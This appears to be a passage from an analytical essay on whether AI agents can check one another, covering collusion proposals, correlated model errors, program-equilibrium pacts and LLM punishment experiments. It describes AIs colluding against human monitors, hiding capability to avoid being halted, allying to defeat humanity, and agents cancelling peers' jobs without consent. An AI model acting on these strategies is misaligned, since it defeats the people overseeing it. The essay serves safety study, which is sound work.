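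Newcomers can also break a pact, because they owe the existing members nothing. New competitors ended many of the cartels that Levenstein and Suslow studied. A new monitor might similarly build a reputation by finding what the others overlooked, but this depends on who pays it. Companies pay for their own credit ratings. In *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011), Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found that as Fitch, a third large rating agency, gained business, the two older agencies gave higher ratings that were worse at predicting default.

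## The case for AI agents checking one another, premise by premise

Several writers have proposed that AI agents check one another, much as auditors, rival firms and opposing lawyers do. Most of the rules these writers have in mind protect humans, but only the AI agents would enforce them. Humans would then be outsiders, like the townspeople downstream of the irrigators, unless they kept some way to reward agents that report violations and stop agents that commit them.

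### Four proposals

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler argues that collusion between AI systems is fragile and that designers can choose conditions that break it. He is answering a common objection to using very capable AI systems for help with AI safety, which is that people can't trust any one system's answer, and a second system used to check the first may collude with it. Collusion is easy among a few similar systems that deal with one another repeatedly and can see what the others do. Designers can make it hard by using many systems with different training and opposed tasks, especially if each system makes a single decision, knows little about the others' situation, and can make the collusion fail by being honest.

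Drexler thinks engineers would want most of these features anyway. A firm that needs a bridge might ask several systems to propose designs and several others to look for flaws. Each would start afresh on every question, with only the information its task requires. He republished the argument in 2022 and added limits on communication to his list. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), he describes an organisation in which AI systems compete to propose and criticise plans, humans choose among the plans, and other systems monitor progress and report back.

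In *Can dumb apes plan for future AI demigods?*, the science-fiction writer David Brin (2023) argues that markets, democracy, science, courts and sport all curb cheating through competition under agreed rules. To get the same effect from AI, he would first have the most capable systems become distinct individuals, since parts of one system, or systems serving one company, cannot be rivals. Humans would then reward them for exposing one another's faults, perhaps with memory and processing power. A system that grew while behaving well could reproduce, but only by dividing into smaller systems that could still compete fairly.

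Brin admits that this last step could be tricky and that some AIs will cheat. He also agreed with a reader that competitive games need referees. In Imagining the Digital Future's *The future is not determined by AI's capabilities*, he still calls reciprocal competition the only method that ever tamed human predators. But courts have judges, sports have umpires, and markets depend on contract law, so his examples support rivalry under an authority at least as well as they support enforcement among equals.

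In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposes that cooperating AIs could, with human help, band together against a selfish one. He draws on the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who argued that early humans did this to anyone who tried to dominate them. Hendrycks calls the coalition an "AI Leviathan", though its power would come from many agents pooling their strength. His proposal is the closest of the four to peer enforcement, and it gives the agents their own reason to take part, because an AI that seizes power threatens other AIs too. They would have no such reason to stop an AI that harms only people. Hendrycks warns that collusion against humans would be catastrophic, and he doesn't want the coalition to be fully independent of humans.

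*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) considers the possibility that AI with general, human-level abilities will first appear as a network of specialised agents that buy services from one another. It proposes confining these agents to a market with guarded connections to the outside world. Each agent would have a permanent cryptographic identity tied to a legal owner, and a reputation that determined what it could do. Before taking on a high-stakes task, an agent would deposit a bond, which it would lose if an independent AI overseer found that it had acted maliciously or negligently. Trading would automatically slow or halt when activity looked dangerous. Human overseers would investigate, and regulators would stop any agent or group from amassing too much computing power. In this design, an agent's peers would do only a small part of the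 enforcement.

| Proposal | What keeps the agents comparable | Why an agent would expose another | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drexler | Critics about as capable as the systems they check | Its task is to find faults | Humans who choose among plans |
| Brin | Large systems divide into smaller ones | Rewards such as processing power | Referees, whom he does not specify |
| Hendrycks | No agent is stronger than all the others combined | Fear of domination | The coalition, with human help |
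| Tomašev and colleagues | Limits on computing power | Its job as a judge or overseer | Market operators, human overseers and regulators |

The proposals differ considerably, but most of their promised benefits depend on five premises: that no agent becomes much more powerful than the rest, that agents differ enough to catch one another's faults, that agents gain more by reporting than by staying silent, that agents cannot secretly make binding agreements with one another, and that reports reach someone who can act on them.

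### If one agent outgrows the rest

Hendrycks says his coalition would be useless against an agent stronger than all the others combined. He notes that wealth among people is very concentrated, and that power among AIs might be too. Comparable power also requires the ability to impose a real loss. He points out that weapons let a weak person kill a strong one, but an AI with few vulnerabilities may be hard to destroy.

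Brin proposes dividing large systems, but this may not divide their power. Suppose one agent has 24 units of power and four others have 5 each. If the large agent splits into four agents with 6 units each, no single agent can defeat all the others. But if those four are copies with the same goals, they may still act as a bloc of 24 against 20. Brin also allows for systems to reproduce by something like mixing two parents' genes, which might produce offspring with less in common.

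*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) proves several theorems about a party that far outgrows its partner in capability. Most of them treat humanity as one party and AI as the other, so they don't show whether AI peers can restrain one another. They are relevant to whether humans could keep rewarding and punishing the agents.

In Mohseni's model, humans and AI divide a fixed stock of resources. An AI that doesn't care about humans will give up resources only in return for what humans add to its output, or to avoid the damage they could do. Suppose AI makes resources five times as productive in human hands, so that people need a fifth of the total to live as well as before AI, and that this share is enough to keep human workers and institutions going. If the AI could produce 70% of its full output without humans, it would give up at most 30% of the resources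 to keep their help, and both sides can gain. If it could produce 90% alone, it would give up at most 10%, and no bargain can leave both sides better off than they would be without each other.

Once the AI needs no help, people can keep their fifth only if it fears them or cares about them. For fear to be enough, they must be able to destroy more than a fifth of what it can produce.

Mohseni assumes without proof that more capable AI will depend less on humans and lose proportionally less in a conflict with them. If new kinds of work for people keep appearing, that dependence might not end. Competition between AIs for human partners would raise the human share, but never above the value of what humans contribute.

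One of the theorems concerns AI variants that may check one another. Aligned variants leave some of their resources to humans, while misaligned variants keep everything and therefore spread faster unless somebody punishes them. Misaligned variants can spread only if their expected punishment is smaller than the share that aligned variants give away. Suppose aligned variants give away 20%, and monitors catch half of the misaligned variants and strip each of 80% of its resources. The expected loss is 40%, which is more than the 20% that aligned variants give away, so misaligned variants die out.

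The result changes if the monitors come from the same population as the agents they monitor, because misaligned monitors report nobody. With these numbers, misaligned variants still die out if they start below half of the population, but take over if they start above half. If aligned variants gave humans 30% instead of 20%, this threshold would fall to a quarter. The more a rule requires agents to give outsiders, the fewer misaligned monitors it can withstand.

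This theorem assumes that variants spread in proportion to the resources they keep. A developer can change that by deciding which models to copy and which to retire, and Mohseni counts retirement as a punishment. The paper's practical advice is to draw monitors from outside the population they watch.

It may also be hard to tell when an agent has become more capable than the others. Mohseni considers a case where highly capable AIs are not too common and humans would halt any AI they knew to be one. A highly capable AI then does best to hide its ability whenever it would lose less by hiding than it expects to gain from being left running. If being left running is worth 10 to the AI and evaluators see through 60% of such attempts, it will hide whenever it would lose less than 4 by doing so. A well-aligned AI would do the same if it valued being left running. The limits that Tomašev and colleagues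 propose could create this incentive, since they include quarantine for agents whose test scores suddenly jump.

### Different models with the same blind spots

Agents of equal power still make poor monitors if they all miss the same things. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined the answers of 71 language models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. Each question had three wrong answers, so two models picking wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. When both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same answer about 60% of the time on average. In a larger set of 349 models, tested mostly on questions with more options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

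Random choice is a weak baseline, because people and models alike find some wrong answers more tempting than others. The differences between pairs of models are more worrying. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

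Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions with known outcomes. Their errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, so they tended to be wrong about the same events and in the same direction. Some answers had probably leaked into the training data, so the exact figures are less certain. The models' developers train on much of the same public text and use similar methods to shape their models' behaviour, which may explain part of the overlap.

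Buying models from several companies is therefore a weak guarantee of independence. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) recommends that auditors measure how similarly the models behave and then check whether that similarity predicts the failures they care about.

Shared errors can greatly reduce the benefit of using several checkers. Suppose each of five checkers misses 20% of faults. If their misses are independent, all five miss only about one fault in 3,000. Now suppose half of each checker's misses come from a blind spot that all five share. All five then miss about one fault in ten, and adding a hundred more checkers with the same blind spot would hardly help.

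Kim and colleagues also tested how one model grades others. The grader marked wrong answers as right when it would have made the same mistake, so it overrated models weaker than itself, particularly those from its own company. It underrated stronger models because it marked them down for correct answers to questions it would have got wrong. A group that relied on its members' assessments of one another might therefore fail to notice that one of them had become more capable than the rest.

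This evidence concerns honest mistakes on tests. Some misconduct, such as deleting a log file, may be much easier to recognise than the right answer to a chemistry question. Shared errors make peers less likely to detect a defection, but they don't show that the models share a motive to hide one.

Copies of one model share habits as well as mistakes, so if training has left a model inclined to excuse a certain kind of misconduct, every copy is inclined to excuse it. When a reader raised the problem of copies in 2022, Drexler replied that for some purposes designers must treat them as a single source of information. Copies can still be useful checkers if they receive different instructions or evidence, but nobody should count them as separate peers. If twenty agents each independently have a 95% chance of staying silent about a plot, the chance that all of them stay silent is about 36%, but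 it rises to 95% if they are copies that always decide alike.

### Whether silence pays better than reporting

Drexler's 2022 version drew a reply from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long argued that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. He imagined twenty systems far more intelligent than the people who built them. If all twenty would do better by cooperating than by betraying one another, he thought it was hubris for people to expect betrayal. The systems would look for a way to cooperate, and they might find one that their designers had missed. For example, each might simulate the systems it could be dealing with and cooperate if enough of them seemed likely to do the same.

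Drexler answered that he had claimed only that some arrangements of AI systems would resist collusion, so an arrangement that fails does not refute him. Dismissing the whole approach would require showing that every arrangement fails, and he had seen no explicit argument for that.

Yudkowsky accepted that some possible set of twenty superintelligences would fail to cooperate, but he doubted that developers could find it with current training methods. He found it easier to believe that weaker systems would fail to cooperate, but asked how people would use them to avoid being destroyed by stronger ones six months later. Drexler proposed using the weaker systems for bounded tasks such as engineering, strategic planning and mock attacks, to build up defences before the stronger systems arrived.

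By this point the two were arguing less about collusion than about what weaker systems could achieve in the time available. Yudkowsky also objected that AIs used to catch one another's lies must reason about deception and other minds. He would rather build an AI that never thought about either.

Other participants disagreed about whether AIs would have any reason to side with one another. One argued that two AIs with different long-term goals are natural enemies because they want to remake the same universe in different ways. Any alliance between them would last only until one could overpower the other, and humans would be as likely to be the ally as the victim. Another replied that even a temporary alliance could destroy humanity.

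Suppose each of two AIs values control of the future at 1 and anything else at 0. If they defeat humanity together and then toss a coin for control, each can expect 0.5. If humans shut both down, each gets 0. So although the two are rivals for control, both prefer the coin toss to being shut down. If each instead valued the other's victory at -1, the coin toss would be worth 0, the same as being shut down, and they would gain nothing from an alliance.

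Developers could try to create such enemies by giving one AI the exact opposite of another's goal. Yudkowsky thought this would take far more control over an AI's goals than anyone has, while his opponent thought a goal would be easy to reverse.

Humans may not need the AIs to be enemies, though. In the example, humans shut down both AIs, including the one that might have informed. If they instead spared the informer and gave it something worth 0.6, it would do better to report. If the plot had only an even chance of success, silence would be worth 0.25, and a reward of 0.3 would be enough. The AI must also expect humans to keep their promise and still be able to deliver the reward. Hendrycks notes that humans may have little to offer advanced AIs, and an AI that wants as many resources as it can get may value a share of the future far more than any reward.

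Drexler's conditions make a plot less likely to succeed. They seem best suited to systems that answer one question and then start afresh. An AI agent that works over many steps can keep notes, exchange messages and meet the same partners again. One of Drexler's readers doubted that anyone could do much to restrict communication between models operating over the internet, and pointed out that language models learn from much of the same text. Drexler replied that these problems affect only some systems and some safeguards. He is right that his claim still holds, but people who depend on a particular group of agents need to know whether its owners have met the conditions. Owners may have commercial reasons to let their agents talk freely and remember what they learn.

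### Promises written in code

Drexler would have agents make single decisions because agents that never meet again cannot punish or reward one another later. But two programs that can read each other may be able to cooperate even in a single meeting. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed how in *Program Equilibrium* (2004), using a model in which each player submits a program that reads the other's and then chooses a move.

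Suppose Ostrom's two herders face the same payoffs but will share the meadow for only one season. One program they could submit, Match, holds back if the other program's text is identical to its own and otherwise overgrazes. Another, Greedy, always overgrazes.

| First herder's program | Second herder's program | First herder earns | Second herder earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match | Match | 10 | 10 |
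| Match | Greedy | 0 | 0 |
| Greedy | Greedy | 0 | 0 |

If both herders submit Match, neither can gain by changing. A herder who switches to Greedy would earn 11 if he overgrazed alone, but the other program detects the difference and overgrazes too, so he earns 0. The herders hold back even though they have no second season, no reputation to protect and no one to punish them. Tennenholtz proved that programs can support, in a single round, roughly the same range of outcomes that the folk theorem establishes for patient players over many rounds.

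Two AI monitors could use the same method against the people who rely on them. Each would run a program that reports everything about the other monitor unless the other is running identical code, in which case it reports nothing. If one monitor switched to honest reporting, its code would no longer match, and the other would report everything about it.

Match is brittle because one extra comma in an otherwise identical program stops it from cooperating. Caspar Oesterheld's *Robust Program Equilibrium* (2019) describes a sturdier program. It usually simulates the other program and copies its move, but with a small probability it cooperates without running the simulation, which stops two such programs from simulating each other forever. If that probability is one in ten, Greedy can exploit it only a tenth of the time and earns an average of 1.1, far less than the 10 it would earn by cooperating.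 The program looks much like the strategy Yudkowsky had suggested for his twenty systems.

Real AI agents would find this harder. Each has to read the other's program and be sure that this program is the one that will run. A language model's behaviour depends on billions of numerical weights, which many companies keep secret and nobody can read like a short program. It also depends on the model's instructions and on whatever it has just read. However, an agent that knows it is dealing with a copy of itself can guess how the other will decide without inspecting anything.

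More capable AIs might overcome these obstacles. One participant in the 2022 exchange suggested that such AIs could use cryptography to prove facts about their goals without revealing anything else. If so, an AI might also be able to prove to people that it would keep a promise to them. Yudkowsky thought that people who could see that clearly into an AI would not need a group of AIs to check one another, since they could build one they knew would cooperate.

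Drexler offers several ways to make a secret pact harder, even among copies. Designers can deny the agents a shared clock so that they cannot time their actions together, and can save an agent's state and rerun it under different conditions to see whether its behaviour changes. An agent that might be facing such a test takes a risk whenever it answers a fellow conspirator.

Reading the agents' messages may not be enough to expose a pact. Oxford Engineering's *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?* (2026) reports that an AI monitor could not tell colluding games from honest ones by reading the agents' conversation, but researchers could by examining activity inside the models. Developers can inspect their own models this way, but an agent normally has no such access to a peer from a rival company.

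### Who can act on a report

An honest report is useful only if the recipient can read it in time and stop the offender. Tomašev and colleagues expect far more interactions between agents than people can follow, and warn that a highly capable system might try to overwhelm or manipulate its human overseers.

Suppose agents carry out a million interactions a day, of which 100 involve a real violation. AI monitors flag 90% of the violations and only 0.5% of the innocent interactions, which produces 90 correct reports and about 5,000 false ones. If people have time to examine 500 reports a day and choose them at random, they will find about nine of the 100 violations. They could rank the reports by how serious they look, but another AI would probably have to do the ranking.

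Automatic brakes can at least give people time to respond. In the market that Tomašev and colleagues describe, a sudden burst of activity could raise an agent's fees, limit how often it acts, or pause all but essential business until someone had investigated the cause. Agents might learn to stay just below the trigger, so the designers would keep the exact thresholds secret and change them. The market would also need a central body to run the identity register and the brakes. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that whoever captured that body, whether powerful people or the agents themselves, could turn the safeguards off or use them against others.

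Mohseni raises a similar difficulty about laws meant to protect humans who have lost their leverage. Somebody has to enforce those laws, and if another AI does it, people's safety depends on how much that AI cares about them, which is the problem the laws were meant to avoid. Hendrycks's coalition faces this problem because the agents that receive a report are the ones that might have agreed to ignore it.

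### What carries over from human cartels

Competition authorities have spent decades learning to break up pacts of silence, and some of their methods may work on AI agents. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) sorts these methods into five groups and suggests a version of each for AI.

| Human measure | Version for AI agents | Main difficulty |
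|---|---|---|
| Fines and bans | Lower scores, loss of tools, exclusion | Owners can relaunch a banned agent in altered form |
| Leniency and rewards for informers | Immunity for the first agent to report, bounties for peers | False reports, and retaliation against informers |
| Audits | Records of messages and actions, random checks, replays | Similar training can look like a secret agreement |
| Market rules | Sealed decisions, restricted messages, newcomers, varied models | The same limits hinder useful cooperation |
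| Independent oversight | Separate teams for building and checking, rotation, a shutdown switch | Too many interactions for people to review |

Some of these measures already have experimental support. Idowu and colleagues describe work by Chica and others on pricing programs that had learned to keep prices high without an explicit agreement. When the designers heavily penalised prices above the market average, the collusion nearly disappeared. Idowu and colleagues also cite Keppo and others, who found less collusion among language-model agents when there were more of them and when they used different algorithms.

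Exclusion, which did much to keep traders honest, may be much weaker against software. Suppose an agent can gain 10 by cheating and will lose 3 in every round that others shun it. Four rounds of exclusion would outweigh the gain if the agent gave each round equal weight. But if its owner can relaunch it under a new name after one round, it loses only 3. This is a good reason to tie every identity to a legal owner and require a bond in advance, as Tomašev and colleagues propose. If overseers can prove 40% of violations, a cheating agent that has posted a bond of 25 can expect to lose 10, which cancels its gain even if it disappears the next day.

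Leniency is harder to apply to AI agents. A cartel's managers know they have fixed prices, but an agent may have learned to collude through trial and error without representing it as collusion, and so have nothing to confess. Agents that do understand the scheme might take turns informing on one another, as people might if the rewards were too large.

Informers also need protection from their former partners. Idowu and colleagues describe a proposal by Banerjee for pricing agents. The authority promises to top up the income of the first agent to cut its price if the others cut theirs to punish it. This removes the fear of a price war, so every agent has a reason to cut first. If the promise works as intended, the authority never has to pay.

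The hardest choice may be how much agents should know about one another. Reputations require lasting identities and visible conduct, but these also help colluding agents remember who kept quiet and who informed. Idowu and colleagues suggest both lasting trust scores and changing pseudonyms, which seem to conflict. An operator could reconcile them by keeping each agent's full record private and showing other agents only a temporary name. The agents could then no longer reward a partner for keeping quiet or punish an informer. They also could not shun a known cheat the way Greif's merchants did, so they would have to leave that to the operator.

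## Experiments on punishment among AI agents

Researchers have started to test whether AI agents will punish a misbehaving peer at their own expense, using the token games that Fehr and Gächter ran with people. Peer enforcement works in such a game if agents spend tokens to punish, target those who gave too little, and give more as a result. Experiments so far have produced conflicting results on all three points.

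### Joining a group with sanctions but rarely using them

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, let agents choose whether to join a group that allowed sanctions. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent joined one of two groups, received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into its group's project, which multiplied them by 1.6 and divided the result equally among the group's members. Only one group allowed sanctions. Its members received 20 more tokens, which they could keep or spend on rewarding or punishing one another. Each token spent on a reward gave the target one token, and each token spent on punishment took away three. The agents could not talk, and their labels changed every round.

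| Model | Average gift, out of 20 | Chose the group with sanctions | Punishments per 100 rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0 |
| o3-mini (medium effort) | 11.1 | 100% | 71 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 60 |

In the human experiment that this one copies, people gave an average of 18.3 tokens and used about five punishments for every three rewards. Llama gave just as much but used about 17 rewards for each punishment.

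A reward moves one token from one agent to another, while a punishment destroys four, one from the punisher and three from its target. But rewards at this rate can't deter a free rider. When the other six agents contribute everything, an agent gains about 15 tokens by keeping its 20 instead of contributing them. One punishment token from each of the others would take away 18, more than the gain. Withholding rewards would not deter the free rider if the agents had all been rewarding one another equally, because it could stop giving rewards too and save as much as it lost. Fear of sanctions therefore probably explains little of Llama's generosity.

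The experiment also can't show whether sanctions raise contributions, because the agents chose their own groups. A model that tends to give may also tend to join the group with sanctions. The last two models in the table gave the least. Both are reasoning models, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. In one explanation, o1-mini wrote that giving nothing maximised its payoff because there were no sanctions. The study ran two other reasoning models only once each, compared with five times for each model in the table.

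### Punishing the wrong player

Teo (2026) makes a cleaner comparison in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* by running the same game with and without a punishment stage. The game used the rules of Herrmann et al.'s experiment with groups of four students, but the players were Qwen 2.5 models of six sizes. In the last round, punishment raises people's contributions by about 12 tokens, but it lowered the models' contributions at every size.

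| Model size (billions) | Last-round gift, no punishment | Last-round gift, with punishment | Who drew more punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.8 | 9.5 | almost no pattern |
| 1.5 | 13.0 | 10.8 | high contributors |
| 3 | 11.5 | 9.1 | no pattern |
| 7 | 15.6 | 13.6 | high contributors |
| 14 | 12.5 | 10.3 | high contributors |
| 32 | 8.0 | 7.5 | low contributors |

Revenge doesn't explain why these agents punished high contributors, though it is probably why some of Herrmann et al.'s students did. The punishment an agent received in one round had almost no relation to the punishment it dealt out in the next, and two of the models punished the largest contributors in the first round, when there was nothing to avenge. Punishing high contributors lowers the payoff from giving. But even the largest model, which mostly punished low contributors, gave no more when it could punish.

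The evidence on whom the agents punished is weak. The 7-billion-parameter model punished low contributors in the first round but high contributors over the whole game, and the pattern also changed with the wording of the prompt. The program that read the agents' answers counted unreadable ones as zero punishment, so the agents may have punished more than it recorded.

Teo also tried calling the same sanction a deduction, a fee, points or a punishment. Depending on the word, the 14-billion model's average gift in the last round ranged from 5.9 to 10.7 tokens, and the 7-billion model's from 12.6 to 16.0. These differences are larger than the effect of the punishment stage. With the word "fee", the 7-billion model gave slightly more than it did without any punishment. It seems safer to conclude that punishment brought these models no reliable gain than that it made them less cooperative.

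### A model trained on its team's reward

Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *Avalon-M1*. They trained a model with 120 billion parameters to work as a small company. One copy acted as chief executive and hired up to eight others, and they all shared files and a message board. Training gave every copy the same credit for the team's total reward, regardless of how much that copy had done. They saved versions of the model between steps 50 and 200 and had them play games that were not part of the training.

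In the public-goods game without punishment, agents gave 49% of their tokens at training step 50, 81% at step 100 and 31% at step 150, before recovering to about half. Every version started generously, but from step 150 on, giving tended to fall as the rounds went on, and in 71% of runs nobody gave anything in the last round. With a punishment stage, agents gave 94–97% at every point in training. That left little to punish, so the threat of punishment was probably the main reason they gave so much.

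In another game, agents fished from a shared stock and could report one another to an authority, but none ever did. They had little to report, since they asked for only 1.00 to 1.06 times the sustainable quota and the stock never collapsed. We therefore can't infer from this result what they would do about an agent that took twice its share.

In a third game, each of eight agents chose between a guaranteed 4 tokens and a larger prize that required at least six of them to cooperate. The share choosing to cooperate fell from 98% to 56% over training. The agents' written reasoning focused more on the risk that too few others would join, but it did not become more selfish. The same doubt might keep agents from punishing a defector when punishment takes several members, as in Boyd et al.'s model.

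### Why the results conflict

A threat works only on an agent whose behaviour depends on what will happen to it. Avalon's agents gave less as cooperation broke down, so there was a decline for punishment to prevent. Teo's models were much more rigid. Their contributions stayed flat or rose over ten rounds, while people's fall, and the largest model usually gave its standard amount even when the prompt said the round was the last.

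Newer models can be rigid too. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested five commercial models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, in a game with no punishment, reported in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*. Six players each start with 40 units and can put up to 4 into a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool misses a target of 120, a catastrophe may destroy everything they have kept. Four of the models gave about an equal share of the target at every level of risk above zero, and four of the five kept giving when the risk was zero and giving could only lose them money. When asked separately, several correctly identified which strategy paid better at a given risk, but they hardly changed what they gave. Models that give the same amount whether the risk of catastrophe is 10% or 90% may not respond to a fine either.

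The prompt also affects how the models behave. Most of these models gave less at zero risk when Huynh and colleagues told them that only their own payoff mattered. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues deliberately gave their agents no goal, so each model falls back on habits from its training.

The price of punishing does not by itself explain how models behave. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues charged one token to remove three, as Teo did, and still found that behaviour differed greatly from one model to the next. It is also unclear whether training on shared rewards produced Avalon's response to punishment, since the response was already present at step 50 and did not change afterwards. It may come from those first 50 steps or from the earlier training, when the model learned from another model's examples.

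Models may also be repeating what they have read about these games. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, tried to prevent this by not telling agents the payoffs of their actions. Agents harvest a shared resource, see what a few peers did and earned, decide whether to give up some of their own payoff to punish any of them, and vote on a common rule. The researchers first ran the game with ten simple programs, whose cooperation faded after punishment ended in round 15, as it does among people. With language models, they report that punishment and learning from successful peers can produce cooperation, but that models differ systematically in how well they sustain it.

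None of this fully explains why punishment worked so well for Avalon's agents and so badly for Teo's. Size, training and wording differ between the two experiments. Separating their effects would require running both models under the same rules and prompts, and recording who punished whom.

### Who writes punishment into the rules

In the experiments described so far, the experimenters supplied the sanctions, but Niranjani, Kumar and Phan (2026), in *Internal vs. External*, tested whether agents would adopt them on their own. Six copies of GPT-OSS-120B played for 40 rounds. Each received 10 tokens a round, the common pool grew by half before the players divided it, and a player could spend a token to take three from another. Every ten rounds, an overseer removed the poorest player. In some runs, the agents could propose and vote on rules every ten rounds. In others, they had to follow the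 best of many sets of rules that an optimisation program had generated beforehand.

Under the program's rules, each agent was to contribute all 10 tokens, announce that it would do so, and spend one token a round punishing an agent that had contributed less. With six players, an agent that keeps its 10 tokens gains 7.5 but loses 15 if each of the other five spends one token punishing it. When only three players remain, it gains 5 and loses 6, so the punishment still outweighs the gain, but only slightly.

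In 30 runs, the agents that wrote their own rules never told one another to spend tokens on punishment, preferring minimum contributions and appeals to fairness. Niranjani and colleagues conclude that a self-governing group is reluctant to make rules that punish its own members. The evidence for this is limited, because only ten of the runs used the public-goods game, the only one of the three games in which players could pay to punish. One of the agents' rules did set a 5% penalty for low contributions, but players could impose it only by spending tokens on punishment. The optimisation program also had a hint, because the prompt for judging its rules included criteria for resisting free riding and using punishment strategically.

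The program's rules scored 0.47 on a measure that combines wealth, survival and conflict, while the agents' own rules scored 0.38. Punishment may not have caused the difference, because the program's rules also required everyone to contribute everything, and if all the agents had obeyed, there would have been no one to punish.

The ranking reversed when Niranjani and colleagues changed the game so that the pool shrank by a quarter. The sensible choice was to contribute nothing, but the program's rules still required full contributions and punishment for anyone who held back. The score was 0.48 under the program's rules, 0.54 under the agents' own rules and 0.51 with no rules. Peers can do harm by faithfully enforcing a rule that nobody can change.

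Rules without enforcement can also fail. In another of Avalon's games, a crew of eight was running out of air, and two had to leave and almost certainly die so that the other six could survive. The crew could draw lots, but nobody could hold a member to the result. Through most of training, enough agents left in time. At step 200, in two of 30 runs, most of those chosen refused to go, nobody took their place, and the air ran out with six or seven still aboard.

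### Contracts, mediators and reputations

Agents might not need to give up points to punish one another if something else made cooperation worthwhile. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of doing this in four games, including the prisoner's dilemma and a three-player public-goods game. They told six models, among them Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, to maximise their own points, and had them play in every combination. In the table, 0% is what the players earn if everyone defects, and 100% is what they earn if everyone cooperates. The last column shows the result of a simulation in which the more successful models gradually replaced the others.

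| Arrangement | Average result | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| New partners, with long records of past play | 23% | not tested |
| New partners, with short records | 32% | not tested |
| Same partners, repeated rounds | 59% | 99% |
| A mediator that plays for those who delegate to it | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts with payments | 80% | 100% |

Without help, the newer models nearly always defected, whether or not they were reasoning models. Only GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated with any regularity. The gap that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues saw in early 2025 between reasoning models and the rest therefore doesn't seem to persist in later models, at least when they are prompted to be selfish.

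The two best arrangements assume away the hardest part of peer enforcement. In the prisoner's dilemma that Tewolde and colleagues used, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and his partner gets nothing. Under a contract that makes a lone defector transfer 2 to his partner, cooperating is better whatever the other player does. The game makes this transfer automatically. Outside the game, someone would have to collect it from a defector who refused, and that enforcer would either be a superior or face the same problem of who will bear the burden of punishing.

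Repeated play and reputation come closer to enforcement among equals, because agents can punish only by ceasing to cooperate. In the version with new partners, agents refused to cooperate 80–100% of the time with a partner that had defected in its last round, much as Greif's merchants refused to deal with cheats. But they also cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record. Because a good reputation did not benefit an agent, the threat of losing it was weaker.

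A longer expected future also didn't increase cooperation. Agents with new partners cooperated less when the game was more likely to continue, although the folk theorem implies that patience makes cooperation easier. Agents that kept the same partner did about equally well whether the chance of another round was 70%, 80% or 90%. This fits the theory, since any chance above 50% is enough to sustain cooperation in this prisoner's dilemma.

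### Many users drawing on one budget

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested agents in settings closer to office work than token games are. In one setting, four to 16 researchers each have an agent that runs jobs overnight, and the agents share a computing budget that can't cover all the jobs. Every agent can start jobs and cancel or shrink other agents' jobs. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message one another achieved 30% of the best possible result, while a single Opus 5 agent acting for all the researchers achieved 64%. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 12% and 32%.

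Part of the trouble was that agents left the work to others. As teams grew from four agents to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66% to 10%. Some models instead interfered too much. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank a peer's jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Sonnet 5 agents did so about once every two runs and Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs without it. The interference was not punishment, because the victim had not broken any agreed limit. But it shows that some agents will readily act against a peer when it serves their own user, and a rule against overuse would have to direct that willingness at agents that break the limit.

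Adding a lead agent with no jobs of its own improved the result at every team size, even when the lead could only give advice. In a related setting, where agents had to merge software changes before a deadline, Opus 5 agents did about as well without a lead as with one, provided they all knew the order of priority. As with Weingast's citizens, a clear public standard did much of what a superior might have done. But the agents had no reason to resist the standard, since nobody was asking them to punish anyone.

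### Stakes, retaliation and outsiders

The designers of token games make sure that punishment can outweigh the offence. In Teo's version, an agent that keeps all its tokens gains 12, and the other three can together take away up to 90. No agent can make a decisive gain, so the games can't show how the others would respond to one, or whether they would still punish if punishing risked something more valuable than tokens.

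These experiments also protect the punisher from revenge. Teo's agents never learned who had punished them, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues changed the agents' labels every round, so a target could not single out its punisher. An experimenter could add Nikiforakis's retaliation stage to a game between AI agents and give some agents more power than others, to see whether weaker agents still punish stronger ones.

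Most importantly, the players in these games punish to protect a project that earns them tokens. Suppose that each token an agent contributed to Teo's project also took one token from a person outside the game. A rule against contributing would protect that person, but an agent that enforced it would pay for the punishment and lose 0.4 tokens for every token its target then kept. Agents that punish free riders might do nothing here, or punish the one member that refused to contribute.

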